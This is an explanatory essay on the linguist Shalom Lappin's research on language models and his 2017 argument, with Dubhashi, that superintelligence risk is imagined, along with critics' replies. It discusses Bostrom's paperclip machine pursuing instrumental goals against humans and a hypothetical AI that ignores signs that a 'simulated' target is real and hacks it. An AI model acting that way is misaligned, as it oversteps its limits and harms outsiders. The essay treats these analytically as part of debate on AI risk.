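# Shalom Lappin on the real and imagined dangers of AI

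## Who is Shalom Lappin, and what does his research on language show?

Shalom Lappin is a computational linguist. He builds and tests computer models of language to find out how people learn and use it. He has also written for a wider public on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), in a 2017 article with the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi, *AI Dangers: Imagined and Real*, and in his 2025 book, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. He argues that fear of superintelligent machines rests on little more than logical possibility, while AI already does economic, social and political harm that governments neglect.

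A deep neural network is a program that learns patterns from data by adjusting numerical weights arranged in many layers. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is a very large neural network trained to predict text and often trained further to follow instructions. Superintelligence would be an artificial agent that far surpasses humans in almost every kind of thinking. Those who fear it consider it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. How seriously to take that fear depends partly on what neural networks learn, and Lappin has studied this most closely for language.

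Lappin trained as a philosopher. According to the curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *Shalom Lappin* (2014), he received his doctorate from Brandeis University in 1975 with a thesis called *The Semantics of Sortal Structure*. He taught philosophy at Ben Gurion University and linguistics at Ottawa, Haifa and Tel Aviv before joining the natural language group at IBM's Watson research centre in 1989. He moved to the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London in 1993, and in 1999 to King's College London, where he worked at different times in the philosophy and computer science departments.

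Lappin directed Gothenburg University's Centre for Linguistic Theory and Studies in Probability (CLASP) from September 2015 to January 2023, according to King's College London's *Professor Shalom Lappin*. The British Academy elected him a Fellow in 2010. He is now Professor of Natural Language Processing at Queen Mary University of London and an emeritus professor at King's.

### The poverty of the stimulus

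Much of Lappin's research bears on a dispute about how children learn language. Linguistic nativism is the view that children are born with knowledge or learning biases specific to language. Its best-known advocate, the American linguist Noam Chomsky, calls what they are born with universal grammar. In *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition* (2010), Clark and Lappin noted that the view had dominated linguistics and cognitive psychology for fifty years.

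Its main support is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Children hear a limited sample of sentences that fits many different grammars, a problem Pearl (2021) describes as unresolvable ambiguity in the data. English questions are a standard example. From "The man is happy" a child can learn to ask "Is the man happy?" by moving the verb to the front. But "The man who is tall is happy" contains "is" twice, and moving the first one to the front produces the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children arrive at the right rule, and nativists hold that they hear too few examples that reveal it to have learned it from them.

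Lappin and Shieber (2007), in *Machine learning theory and practice as a source of insight*, called this at root a "What else could it be?" argument. They first conceded that no learner starts without bias. Even a spam filter that adds up the weights of suspicious words has a built-in assumption that individual words indicate spam. In that minimal sense, everybody believes in universal grammar. Linguists disagree about whether the bias is strong (elaborate and specific to language) or weak (simple and also useful for other tasks). If a program with a weak bias learns some piece of grammar from the available data, the claim that nobody could learn it without a strong bias is false.

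They also doubted that the stimulus is so poor. Pullum and Scholz had found examples of the supposedly missing questions in the language children hear. Chouinard and Clark had found that parents rephrase 50 to 67 per cent of the errors made by children aged two to two and a half, which gives those children a good deal of correction.

Part of the case is mathematical. Chomsky's "principles and parameters" model treats the newborn's language faculty as a set of switches, where one setting gives Swahili and another Japanese. The speed of children's learning requires a bias of some sort, but it gives no reason to prefer a short list of innate switches. When a learner chooses from a finite set of grammars, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the set, and the number of switches is a poor guide to that size. Two hundred on/off switches allow 2^200 grammars. About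 a million switches (2^20), of which at most ten leave their default position in any one grammar, allow fewer than (2^20)^10 grammars, which is also 2^200. The longer list is therefore no harder to learn than the shorter one.

Clark and Lappin (2011) extended the criticism to book length in *Linguistic Nativism and the Poverty of the Stimulus*. In their reconstruction, nativists argue that children learn language either by general methods or by methods with strong linguistic biases, and that because no general method could learn a natural language from what children hear, children must have those biases. This argument depends on the claim that general methods must fail, which some linguists had supported with a theorem that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published in 1967.

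Gold imagined a learner who hears the sentences of a language one at a time and guesses the language after each. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is correct and never changes. Gold proved that no learner who hears only correct sentences can do this for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. In the proof, a hostile teacher repeats one sentence until the learner guesses the language that contains only that sentence, then adds a second and repeats it until the learner guesses the language that contains only those two, and so on forever. The learner keeps guessing finite languages even though every sentence comes from the infinite one.

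Clark and Lappin accept the theorem but deny that it describes children, whose parents are not hostile teachers. Gold also required learners to succeed exactly, which people rarely if ever do, and allowed them unlimited time and data, which people do not have. And human languages need not form a class of the kind he proved unlearnable. Clark and Eyraud had described a class that includes infinite languages with relative clauses and yes/no questions, and a simple algorithm that learns it efficiently from correct sentences alone. Their work shows that such a class is compatible with Gold's result, but not that English belongs to one.

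Their most persuasive point is that when sentences arrive at random, the absence of a sentence is evidence that the grammar doesn't permit it. In Gold's setting it isn't evidence, because the teacher may be holding the sentence back. Suppose that five types of sentence are possible and a learner hears three of them, once each. A grammar that permits only those three, with equal probability, gives the data a probability of 1/27, while one that permits all five gives 1/125. The learner should therefore prefer the narrower grammar, even if nobody has said that the other two types are wrong.

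These arguments remove one reason to accept nativism, but they don't show that it is false. Lappin and Shieber said that machine learning can show that a way of learning would work, but psychologists and neuroscientists have to discover which way children use.

### Predicting what sounds natural

Lappin's experiments study adults rather than children. In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) proposed that a speaker's grammar could be a probability distribution over all strings of words, rather than a division of them into grammatical and ungrammatical, as the traditional view holds. As evidence, they used native speakers' ratings of acceptability, meaning how natural a sentence sounds. They took 500 sentences from the British National Corpus and used Google Translate to put each into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and back into English, which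 often damaged the sentences. They then paid online workers to rate the 2,000 results along with the originals. The ratings were spread along the scale and did not cluster into two groups.

Probability alone cannot predict such ratings. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" sound equally natural, but "yak" is a rare word, so the second sentence is much less probable. Long sentences suffer in the same way. The researchers therefore corrected for both, and among the most successful of their corrections was a score called SLOR:

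SLOR = (log P_model − log P_unigram) / sentence length

P_model is the probability that the language model gives to the whole sentence. P_unigram is the product of the frequencies of its words, treating them as independent. Suppose two sentences have eight words each. For the first, log P_model is −40 and log P_unigram is −64. For the second, which has rarer words, they are −56 and −80. The second scores far lower on raw probability, but SLOR is (−40 + 64)/8 = 3 for the first and (−56 + 80)/8 = 3 for the second, so the rarer words no longer lower its score.

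The models learned from about 100 million words of plain text, with no information about grammar or acceptability. The best was a recurrent neural network, which reads word by word and keeps a running record of what came before. On the British National Corpus sentences, its SLOR scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.53 with average human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without the correction, the correlation was 0.32. A model should not be expected to reach 1, because individual speakers also disagree. When Lau and colleagues compared single speakers with the average of the others, the correlation was about 0.67 or 0.71, depending on the method.

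Later models did better. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, tested bidirectional models, which use the words on both sides of each position. The best reached 0.70 to 0.74 with a scoring formula that corrects for length but not for rare words. In 2026 Jang, Lappin and others reported 0.89 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lappin (2026) sets out all three results in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, but they are not directly comparable. The 0.89 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the ratings, and the researchers obtained it by asking the model for a rating instead of computing one from probabilities. This change of method matters, since one open model, InternVL3-8B, scored 0.88 when asked for a rating and 0.72 when the rating was computed from its probabilities.

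The same experiments give a reason not to equate good prediction with human-like processing. When people read a passage before rating a sentence, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, which Lau and colleagues attribute to the mental effort of processing the passage. A picture has hardly any such effect on people, but it compresses the models' ratings much as a text compresses human ratings. Lappin reports the suggestion that people can ignore a picture when they judge a sentence, whereas a model still processes it as part of the context.

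Linguists in Chomsky's tradition had a different complaint, that damaged translations are a poor test of syntax. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*. The title refers to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which Chomsky had offered in the 1950s as a sentence that is grammatical but wildly improbable, concluding that probability was the wrong basis for a grammar. They conceded that this example fails as it stands, since the reversed sentence is about 38 times less probable under even a simple model of three-word sequences. They then ran two kinds of model from the 2016 study on material that syntacticians care about: 150 contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, the examples in a textbook by David Adger, and all 120 orderings of Chomsky's five words.

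The models explained between 13 and 31 per cent of the variation in ratings on the journal and textbook examples, which a grammar that only sorts sentences into good and bad is not designed to do. When the models were used to sort sentences this way, however, they explained at most 29 per cent of the variation on the textbook examples, compared with 75 per cent for Adger's own classification. They also ranked the wrong sentence higher in 23 or 24 per cent of the journal pairs. Lau and colleagues had found the same weakness in their recurrent network, which had a SLOR correlation of only 0.23 on a set of Adger's examples.

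The comparison is not quite even, because the rival "grammar" for the journal examples was the set of asterisks and question marks that linguists had printed beside their sentences, and those marks are themselves judgements of acceptability. Sprouse and colleagues call this an idealised upper bound and admit that no single formal grammar covers all the cases. Lappin and Lau answered them the same year in *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*. The original article had already stated that settling the matter would take a formal grammar joined to a precise theory of sentence processing, so that it too predicts ratings. Until somebody builds one, the probabilistic models have the better claim to explain ratings in general, but the objection shows that in 2018 the models missed many of the fine contrasts on which syntactic theory rests.

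### Verbs and their subjects

Subject-verb agreement is a narrower test. In "The students enrolled in the program submit a final project", the noun nearest to the verb is "program", but the verb agrees with "students". A system that uses only neighbouring words will choose the wrong verb form, so success suggests some sensitivity to hierarchical structure.

In 2016 Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg found that a recurrent network handled such sentences with high accuracy, but did less well with more distracting nouns in between. Bernardy and Lappin confirmed the pattern in 2017 with other types of network and longer chains of distractors. People also find these sentences harder as distractors are added, so the networks' performance so far seemed roughly like that of humans.

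The next generation of models, built on the transformer design behind today's LLMs, at first looked worse. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2 and two of another transformer, RoBERTa. The models were almost perfect on "The keys that the man holds are for his car". With three more words, in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds", their accuracy on the inner verb, "holds", fell below chance, which is worse than people generally do.

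Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that the comparison was unfair, because the human subjects had received instructions and the models had not. He gave two versions of the language model Chinchilla a prompt with two example sentences, which was less guidance than the people had received. The smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger one did better than people almost throughout. Both improved with eight examples. Chinchilla is also several times larger than GPT-2, so size may account for part of the change, but the 2022 result can no longer be taken to show a limit on how well transformers can handle nested sentences.

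Lappin says the models now differ from people by being too good. Following Oh and Linzen, he attributes this to transformers having perfect access to a long stretch of text, whereas people cope with limited memory by filtering and discarding information.

### Networks as theories, and the quarrel over children

In *Deep Learning and Linguistic Representation* (2021), Lappin concluded from work of this kind that deep neural networks can serve as alternative theories of linguistic knowledge, competing with the grammars that linguists write. In *Assessing the Strengths and Weaknesses of Large Language Models* (2023), he defends the idea against Chomsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who regard LLMs as defective because they contain no explicit grammar. Lappin replies that this objection assumes what it is meant to prove. Linguists infer that people have symbolic rules in their heads,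 but nobody has observed these rules, and people may store their language as patterns spread over many units, as networks do.

Some evidence supports him. Transformers learn a good deal of hierarchical structure without being taught it. Recurrent networks with built-in syntactic trees generally did no better than plain ones, and in one experiment did worse, which suggests that explicit grammar isn't what they lack. The evidence on adding such trees to transformers was still unclear when he wrote. The book extends the claim to meaning. Formal semantics tries to state the conditions under which each sentence is true, and Lappin holds that a network that pairs sentences with suitable images of the situations they describe achieves a major part of that aim.

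Calling a network a theory raises two problems. Sprouse and colleagues ask whether a network that captured all the contrasts would be an existing syntactic theory in another form, and so not a rival to it. Lappin himself raises the second problem, which is that networks are opaque, while a theory should make its subject easier to understand. He and Bernardy designed a type of network whose every step can be traced. It did well on nested brackets in artificial languages but poorly on agreement in natural ones.

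Lappin is more cautious about what LLMs show about how children learn language. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that LLMs are a viable model of how people acquire language and count as evidence against Chomsky's universal grammar. Lappin agrees in part. LLMs acquire syntax without strong linguistic biases, so they show what a learner can in principle extract from text. He and Shieber made the same point in 2007 with far weaker programs. But Lappin thinks Piantadosi goes well beyond the evidence in implying that people learn in the same way. LLMs train on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears, and mostly without the conversation that children need. Following Warstadt and Bowman, he says the proper test is to restrict a model to the data and surroundings of a child and see what it learns.

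The poverty of the stimulus is a claim about what can be learned from the limited language a child is exposed to, so a model trained on a large part of the internet does not refute it. Lappin's case against nativism therefore still depends more on the mathematics of learning than on the success of LLMs.

Chomsky's side has not conceded, and in a 2023 article he and his co-authors maintained that LLMs do little more than recombine their training data and that they do not learn language as people do. Lappin rejects the first claim. On the second, he answers that too little is known about human learning to be sure, and that learning differently would not be a defect in a tool anyway, just as it is not a fault in an aircraft that it does not fly like a bird. This answer defends LLMs as engineering but not as theories of human language, where likeness to people matters.

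Lappin comes close to his opponents' view on whether language models can help explain why human languages take the forms they do. Human languages share many tendencies, and a good theory should explain why some imaginable languages are unlikely or impossible for people. One proposed explanation is that languages balance brevity against the complexity of what they express, for instance by keeping common words short. Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2019 that recurrent networks that had to develop a code for communicating gave the most common messages the longest expressions. In simulations by Lian and colleagues in 2021, networks tended to reproduce the patterns in their training data, efficient or not. If transformers behave the same way, Lappin writes, they will be unable to tell plausible languages from implausible ones and will offer no insight into the pressures that shaped human languages.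 Both experiments used the older recurrent design, so their results may not hold for transformers. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, still describe what language models have learned about grammar as hotly debated.

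## Why did Lappin and Dubhashi call the danger from superintelligence imagined?

In February 2017 Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, of Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, published *AI Dangers*, a three-page opinion piece in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They started from an open letter of January 2015 in which well-known scientists and technologists called for research on AI's effects on society. They complained that the press had exaggerated this into predictions of doom. But some serious writers did expect superintelligent machines to threaten humanity's survival, and Dubhashi and Lappin set out to answer them before turning to automation, which they considered the real danger.

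### The intelligence explosion

The fear of superintelligence is older than modern AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Later writers used the term "singularity" for the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they far exceed human ability.

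The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted a singularity around 2045. He relies on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, and expects AI to advance along with the hardware. Dubhashi and Lappin objected that Moore's Law concerns the speed of chips, not the intelligence of the programs that run on them. Moore's Law will also eventually meet physical limits. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a companion piece in the same issue, the AI researcher Alan Bundy (2017) added that AI needs new algorithms and concepts as well as speed and memory.

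This is a strong reply to Kurzweil but not to Good, whose argument requires no particular growth in hardware. It does require that improvements not become much harder to find as machines get better. Suppose that the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to a machine's ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain approaches 20 points but never reaches it. If every round instead adds at least 10 points, there is no ceiling, and growth can be explosive if the rounds also keep getting shorter. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), argues that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. So Dubhashi and Lappin's scepticism about an explosion can still reasonably be defended.

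Doubts about an intelligence explosion don't rule out superintelligence, though. Machines could surpass human ability gradually, with people doing much of the work of improving them, and still be dangerous once they did.

### Narrow tasks and labelled data

Dubhashi and Lappin accepted that deep neural networks had greatly improved speech and image recognition, which they credited to faster processors and larger datasets. But they called the jump from there to superintelligence "more than fanciful".

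Almost all the advances had come from supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, such as the label "cat" on a photograph. Most of the world's data has no labels. The successes were also in narrow tasks that needed no complex reasoning. Progress had come in irregular and often unexpected spurts, not exponentially, and no algorithm improved itself in the loop that Good had described. Lappin and Dubhashi cited Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, three leaders of deep learning, who had written in a 2015 review that major progress would come from systems that combine representation learning with complex reasoning.

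This was a fair picture of the field at the time, but two parts of it are now out of date. LLMs learn to predict text through self-supervised learning, in which the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data. The models are no longer narrow either. A single LLM can translate, write software and answer questions about law or medicine, and the best can work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks on their own.

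The point that progress comes in irregular spurts has held up better, but it is less reassuring than Lappin and Dubhashi thought. If breakthroughs arrive unexpectedly, it is as risky to predict confidently that none will come soon as to predict that one will.

Good's self-improvement loop requires machines that can both come up with ideas for better machines and write the code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so it does a good part of the work of building its successors, but writing code to a researcher's plan is different from having the idea.

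Dubhashi and Lappin were right about this premise for longer than they were about the others. In 2017 they could say that no algorithm worked in such a loop. Today machines do part of the loop's work under human direction.

Lappin and Dubhashi's own worry about jobs is in some tension with this part of the article. They reported, with evident sympathy, the view that no form of employment is immune to automation, which would include AI research. Bundy avoided this difficulty because he expected automation to come from a coalition of narrow systems, with people to coordinate them and to step in when a system couldn't handle a problem.

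### Copying the brain

Kurzweil had proposed another route to superintelligence, which was to scan a human brain, copy its structure into a computer and run the copy on faster hardware. Dubhashi and Lappin replied that a complete map of the brain's connections, or connectome, would not be enough to reproduce thought. Biologists had essentially mapped the connectome of the nematode worm by 2006 and still understood little about how its simple brain works. Dubhashi and Lappin also pointed to the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro European programme that ran into trouble when many leading neuroscientists questioned its basic assumptions.

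The worm is a telling example because its nervous system is tiny compared with a human one. Strictly, it shows that mapping a nervous system does not bring understanding of it, whereas Kurzweil hoped that an accurate enough copy would work even if nobody understood it. But a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a copy would need, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

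Häggström, whose book was one of the article's targets, complained that at a seminar in May 2016 Dubhashi and Lappin had rejected Kurzweil's whole proposal after mentioning a single potential complication. His complaint matters less than it might, because copying the brain is only one possible route to superintelligence. Dubhashi and Lappin observed that programs often do a task more efficiently when they don't work as the brain does. The systems that have since made their picture of AI outdated did not come from brain scans, so the failure of that route would be little evidence against the others.

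### The paperclip machine

Dubhashi and Lappin found a subtler argument in recent books by "a mathematician" and "a philosopher". The philosopher is Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). The mathematician is Olle Häggström, a colleague of Dubhashi's at Chalmers, who wrote *Here Be Dragons* (2016). The article's reference number mistakenly points to a book by the journalist John Markoff instead.

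Bostrom's thought experiment concerns a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As it gets better at this, it may adopt instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it achieve something else. For example, it may try to acquire metal and electricity to make more paperclips. People also use metal and electricity, they might switch the machine off, and their bodies contain matter it could use. A sufficiently capable machine could therefore destroy humanity without malice, because its goal gives it no reason not to.

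Dubhashi and Lappin did not dispute this reasoning, but they complained that both books showed a "striking lack of engagement" with existing technology. They thought the closest thing to a paperclip machine was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Google DeepMind had combined it with deep learning to play Atari games and to beat a champion at Go. But Dubhashi and Lappin said DeepMind's own scientists agreed that the technology was still primitive for more complex tasks.

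That objection is about timing, whereas Bostrom's argument is conditional. He argues that if people build a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal, it may do terrible things. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made a similar point in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had used a survey of researchers to argue against Bostrom. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom's case does not rest on predictions of when superhuman AI will arrive.

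Bundy was calm for a different reason. He thought the danger came from machines that are too dumb. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but could not move the pieces on a board. People who see a machine excel in one area wrongly expect it to be competent in others. A medical program might then recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range. Such mistakes threaten individuals, he wrote, but not humanity, unless somebody is foolish enough to put such a machine in charge of weapons of mass destruction. He wanted AI systems to recognise the limits of their competence and warn their users.

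In a letter to *Communications of the ACM* in April 2017, Myriam Abramson objected that four narrow programs were a poor sample of the field and that recent methods would reduce the need for labelled data. Bundy answered that she was making the mistake he had described, extrapolating from success in a narrow area to success in general. Abramson predicted the direction of the technology more accurately.

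A hypothetical case is relevant to both Bundy and the paperclip machine. Suppose a company asks an AI system to break into a practice network and tells it that everything it can reach is simulated, but has connected it to the internet by mistake. The system finds signs that one of its targets is real, ignores them and breaks in.

Such a system differs from the paperclip machine because people asked it to hack and misinformed it about where it was. But it harms outsiders by putting a task ahead of signs that it should stop, which is the kind of failure the thought experiment illustrates. Bundy's contrast between dumb and smart machines doesn't fit this case. The system misjudges its situation, as he would have predicted, but the mistake does damage only because the system is skilled enough to break in, and the same mistake would do more damage in a more capable system.

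### "Mere logical possibility"

The article's best-known claim is that much, if not all, of the case for existential risk "seems to rest on mere logical possibility". Superintelligent machines are logically possible, but so are countless other disasters. Dubhashi and Lappin therefore proposed two conditions for deciding how to respond to a threat: a good analysis and estimate of the risk, and a good understanding of the natural or technological processes behind it.

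They argued that climate change and the gene-editing technique CRISPR meet both conditions, while superintelligence meets neither. In a blog post, Häggström (2013) had already granted that climate science stands on "incomparably firmer ground" than hypotheses about an intelligence explosion, though he defended such hypotheses as scientific because people can reason towards them from things they can test.

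Dubhashi and Lappin approved of some work on AI safety. They praised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, for grounding its concerns in real machine learning. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Like the paperclip machine, the robot has a harmless goal and causes damage that its designers forgot to forbid, but on a scale that engineers can study. The disagreement with Bostrom is therefore narrower than the article's title suggests. Both sides wanted research on machines that pursue goals in harmful ways, but Dubhashi and Lappin wanted it confined to machines that people already knew how to build.

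Häggström replied on his blog the same month. The philosopher Karl Popper had pointed out that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Häggström (2017) used the word "vulgopopperian" for people who find a similar imbalance in every dispute and always place the burden of proof on the other side. He set out two hypotheses. The first is that superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not reach it by 2100 except perhaps by extreme luck. The second is that it is relatively easy and within reach by then. He said Dubhashi and Lappin treated the first as true until somebody built a superintelligence, and dismissed all evidence for the second as mere logical possibility.

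Häggström added that an opponent could use the same trick in reverse, by assuming that superintelligence is easy until someone proves there is an insurmountable obstacle. He thought the burden of proof should fall equally on both hypotheses. That seems right, because both are claims about what engineers will manage to do in a fixed period.

Dubhashi responded in June 2017 at a conference in Gothenburg. In *Singularities and Cognitive Computing* (Dubhashi, 2017), he took Häggström to be suggesting a probability of 50 per cent for each hypothesis, though Häggström had not written that. Dubhashi's main answer was that both hypotheses are too vague to have any meaningful probability. He said that a fundamental logical or technological limit would be evidence that superintelligence is hard, but he knew of no convincing one. Evidence that it is within reach would be technical progress, and in 2017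 he thought the technology was very far from what it would need to be.

This is more careful than the joint article and exposes a weakness in it. Dubhashi and Lappin wrote in a single sentence that a meaningful estimate of the probability is difficult to compute and that the probability is "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". If nobody can estimate a risk, nobody can know that it is tiny. That uncertainty justifies a wide range of estimates rather than a low one. Evidence about the technology could justify a low estimate, but much of that evidence has since changed. By Dubhashi's own test, general-purpose models that write most of a laboratory's code count in favour of the second hypothesis. They don't prove it, and how far they should raise anyone's estimate is debatable.

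Even a one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and few governments would ignore a danger of that size. Somebody on Facebook asked Dubhashi whether he and Lappin had considered a small probability with such high stakes. He answered sarcastically that they also ignored the chance of a black hole appearing at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and destroying the world.

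The joke has a serious point, which is that anyone can invent a catastrophe, attach a tiny probability to it and demand action. But a good reply in the same discussion was that physicists had examined the black hole scenario and published strong arguments that the risk is small, and nobody had done the same for superintelligence. Such findings are a reason to stop worrying about a remote danger, but if nobody has investigated it, there is reason to do so once somebody can describe how the harm would come about, as Bostrom had.

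The second condition, an understanding of what causes the threat, makes sense as a test for expensive or drastic measures, because without it a government may spend heavily on the wrong remedy. It makes less sense as a test for research, which is how people come to understand a threat. Climate science can meet both conditions today because scientists worked on it for decades before it could. Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who also played down the fear of superintelligence, had drawn this distinction in *Communications of the ACM* in 2015. They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating how people might lose control of intelligent machines, however small they judged the risk to be.

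*Communications of the ACM* published a letter answering Dubhashi and Lappin in March 2017, in a column that researchr lists under the heading "Address the consequences of AI in advance". Whether a danger lies beyond the foreseeable future matters less than whether it will arrive before people are ready for it. If making powerful systems safe takes thirty years of work, a danger forty years away leaves little time to spare. The "foreseeable future" also proved short, since few people in 2017 foresaw what LLMs would be able to do nine years later.

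### What researchers believe

Dubhashi and Lappin supported their low estimate by writing that most researchers at the forefront of AI agreed with them, but they cited no survey. John Markoff (2016) likewise reported in the *New York Times* that most AI researchers discounted an intelligence explosion, and Jerry Kaplan wrote in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that few of them shared the public's picture of machines that escape control and kill everyone. But a researcher can doubt an explosion and still take the risk from advanced AI seriously, as Russell did. And when Dubhashi later dismissed surveys on superintelligence as "gut feelings and nothing more", he also weakened his and Lappin's appeal to majority opinion.

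Some leading researchers now consider the danger far greater than "exceedingly small". In December 2024, Hinton put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. His estimate alone doesn't show what most researchers think.

Dubhashi and Lappin relied on a 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who now disagree about the danger. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun still openly dismisses such fears.

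## What does Lappin think language models can and cannot do?

In 2017 Lappin and Dubhashi dismissed superintelligence by pointing out that AI programs were narrow and learned from labelled data. LLMs soon made that description out of date. In *Assessing the Strengths and Weaknesses of Large Language Models* (online November 2023, in print 2024), Lappin judged four common objections to LLMs weak and several others strong.

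### Four objections he rejects

Lappin rejected the common criticism that LLMs only recombine their training data. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues had called them "stochastic parrots", a name others took up. Lappin replied that transformers predict the properties of proteins and new molecular structures. He also cited an experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues, in which artificial agents that used LLMs learned to carry out complex commands in a simulated world, although the commands matched nothing in their training set. Such examples refute the claim that the models only repeat what they have seen, but they don't show how far from its training data a model can go. Lappin's later doubts centred on that question.

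Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot grasp meaning, because it never connects words with things in the world or with what speakers intend. Lappin answered that the contexts in which a word appears in text already reveal a good deal of its meaning. Developers can also train models on both text and pictures. GPT-4, for instance, could explain what was funny about a photograph.

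Gary Marcus and Chomsky made the other two objections, that LLMs have no symbolic rules and do not learn as humans do. Lappin thought the first objection assumed what it was meant to prove. He replied to the second that people should judge an engineering device by how well it does its task, and that nobody objects to aircraft for not flying like birds.

### The limits he accepts

Lappin gave more weight to the evidence that LLMs draw inferences unreliably. In the standard test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" implies that some men are playing a sport. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, did well when the test pairs came from the same collection as its training pairs. In 2019 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried it on pairs from other collections,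 which is called out-of-domain testing, and its accuracy fell.

In 2021, Talman and colleagues trained BERT on sentence pairs that they had corrupted into nonsense and tested it on sensible ones, then did the reverse. Both times, BERT scored far higher than a model that relied on meaning should have, so it was probably picking up clues in the choice and arrangement of words. Lappin noted that people make mistakes in inference too, but their performance declines more gradually on unfamiliar cases and more sharply on nonsense.

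LLMs also invent facts. Lappin's example is a lawyer who sued the airline Avianca and cited six precedents he had found with ChatGPT, none of which the judge could trace. The lawyer explained that he had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered yes. Training on pictures does not solve this problem, because a model can accurately describe a picture of something that does not exist, such as a unicorn.

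The models are opaque as well, partly for a mathematical reason. For a linear function f, f(a + b) always equals f(a) + f(b), so researchers can study the parts of an input separately and add up the results. Neural networks use functions that break this rule, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) is 3 + 0 = 3, but ReLU(3 − 3) is 0. After many layers of such functions, it is generally impossible to work back from the output to what produced it. Researchers can switch off parts of a network or look for traces of grammar in its internal states, but Lappin considers these methods indirect.

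Opacity is an awkward limit for a sceptic to rely on, because nobody can be very confident that a model reaches its answers by matching patterns if its workings are hidden.

Lappin also suspected that transformers might miss patterns common to human languages, though the experiments behind this suspicion used older networks. And he worried that only large companies could afford to build such models.

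### A new reason for the same conclusion

By 2025 Lappin credited the models with more, almost reversing the 2017 picture. In *The Deep Learning Revolution in AI*, Lappin (2025) wrote that LLMs solve difficult programming problems and create new proofs of theorems, and that such inferences are not simple variations on patterns in old data. He praised transformers for applying what they have learned to new tasks with very little extra training.

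Lappin's view of superintelligence did not change. According to Queen Mary University of London's *New Book* (2025), his *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, published in June 2025, distinguishes imagined dangers from the real problems that AI is creating, as the 2017 article did. Queen Mary's *EECS professor reveals urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats* reports his argument that fears of superintelligent machines are not based on the engineering realities of current systems.

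He explained the new reason in *Terminators and Parrots*, published in Quillette in October 2025. The essay attacks two extremes, Bender's view that LLMs are parrots and Google DeepMind's view, in a report of April 2025, that developers could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. AGI would be an AI system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Lappin answered Bender by listing what the models can do, including proving difficult theorems that human mathematicians had not managed to prove. He answered DeepMind by arguing that the models cannot reason or plan deeply across domains and do worse the further a task lies from their training data.

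Lappin offers three signs of general intelligence rather than a definition: the agent's behaviour is goal-directed, its behaviour is volitional, and it plans rationally and efficiently over a wide range of domains. He thinks current models show only the first. None of the three requires consciousness, so he can set aside the dispute between philosophers such as David Chalmers and John Searle about whether a machine could have a mind.

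In June 2026 Lappin summed up his position by calling LLMs "neither stochastic parrots nor agents of general intelligence". Over nine years, the main obstacle he sees has changed from narrow supervised learning to weak reasoning outside familiar domains, but his conclusion about superintelligence has stayed much the same.

It is reasonable to find a better reason for an old belief, and Lappin has been more willing than many sceptics to admit what the models can do. But the first obstacle was overcome within a few years, which is a reason to doubt that the second is permanent. The limits of current systems are also weak evidence about what their successors will be able to do. Lappin wrote in 2025 that a small amount of extra training is enough to adapt a model to a new task. If so, developers can often fix poor performance on new tasks.

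### Stories and scientific sentences

The evidence for the new obstacle comes from experiments. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (June 2026) collects the ones Lappin finds most convincing.

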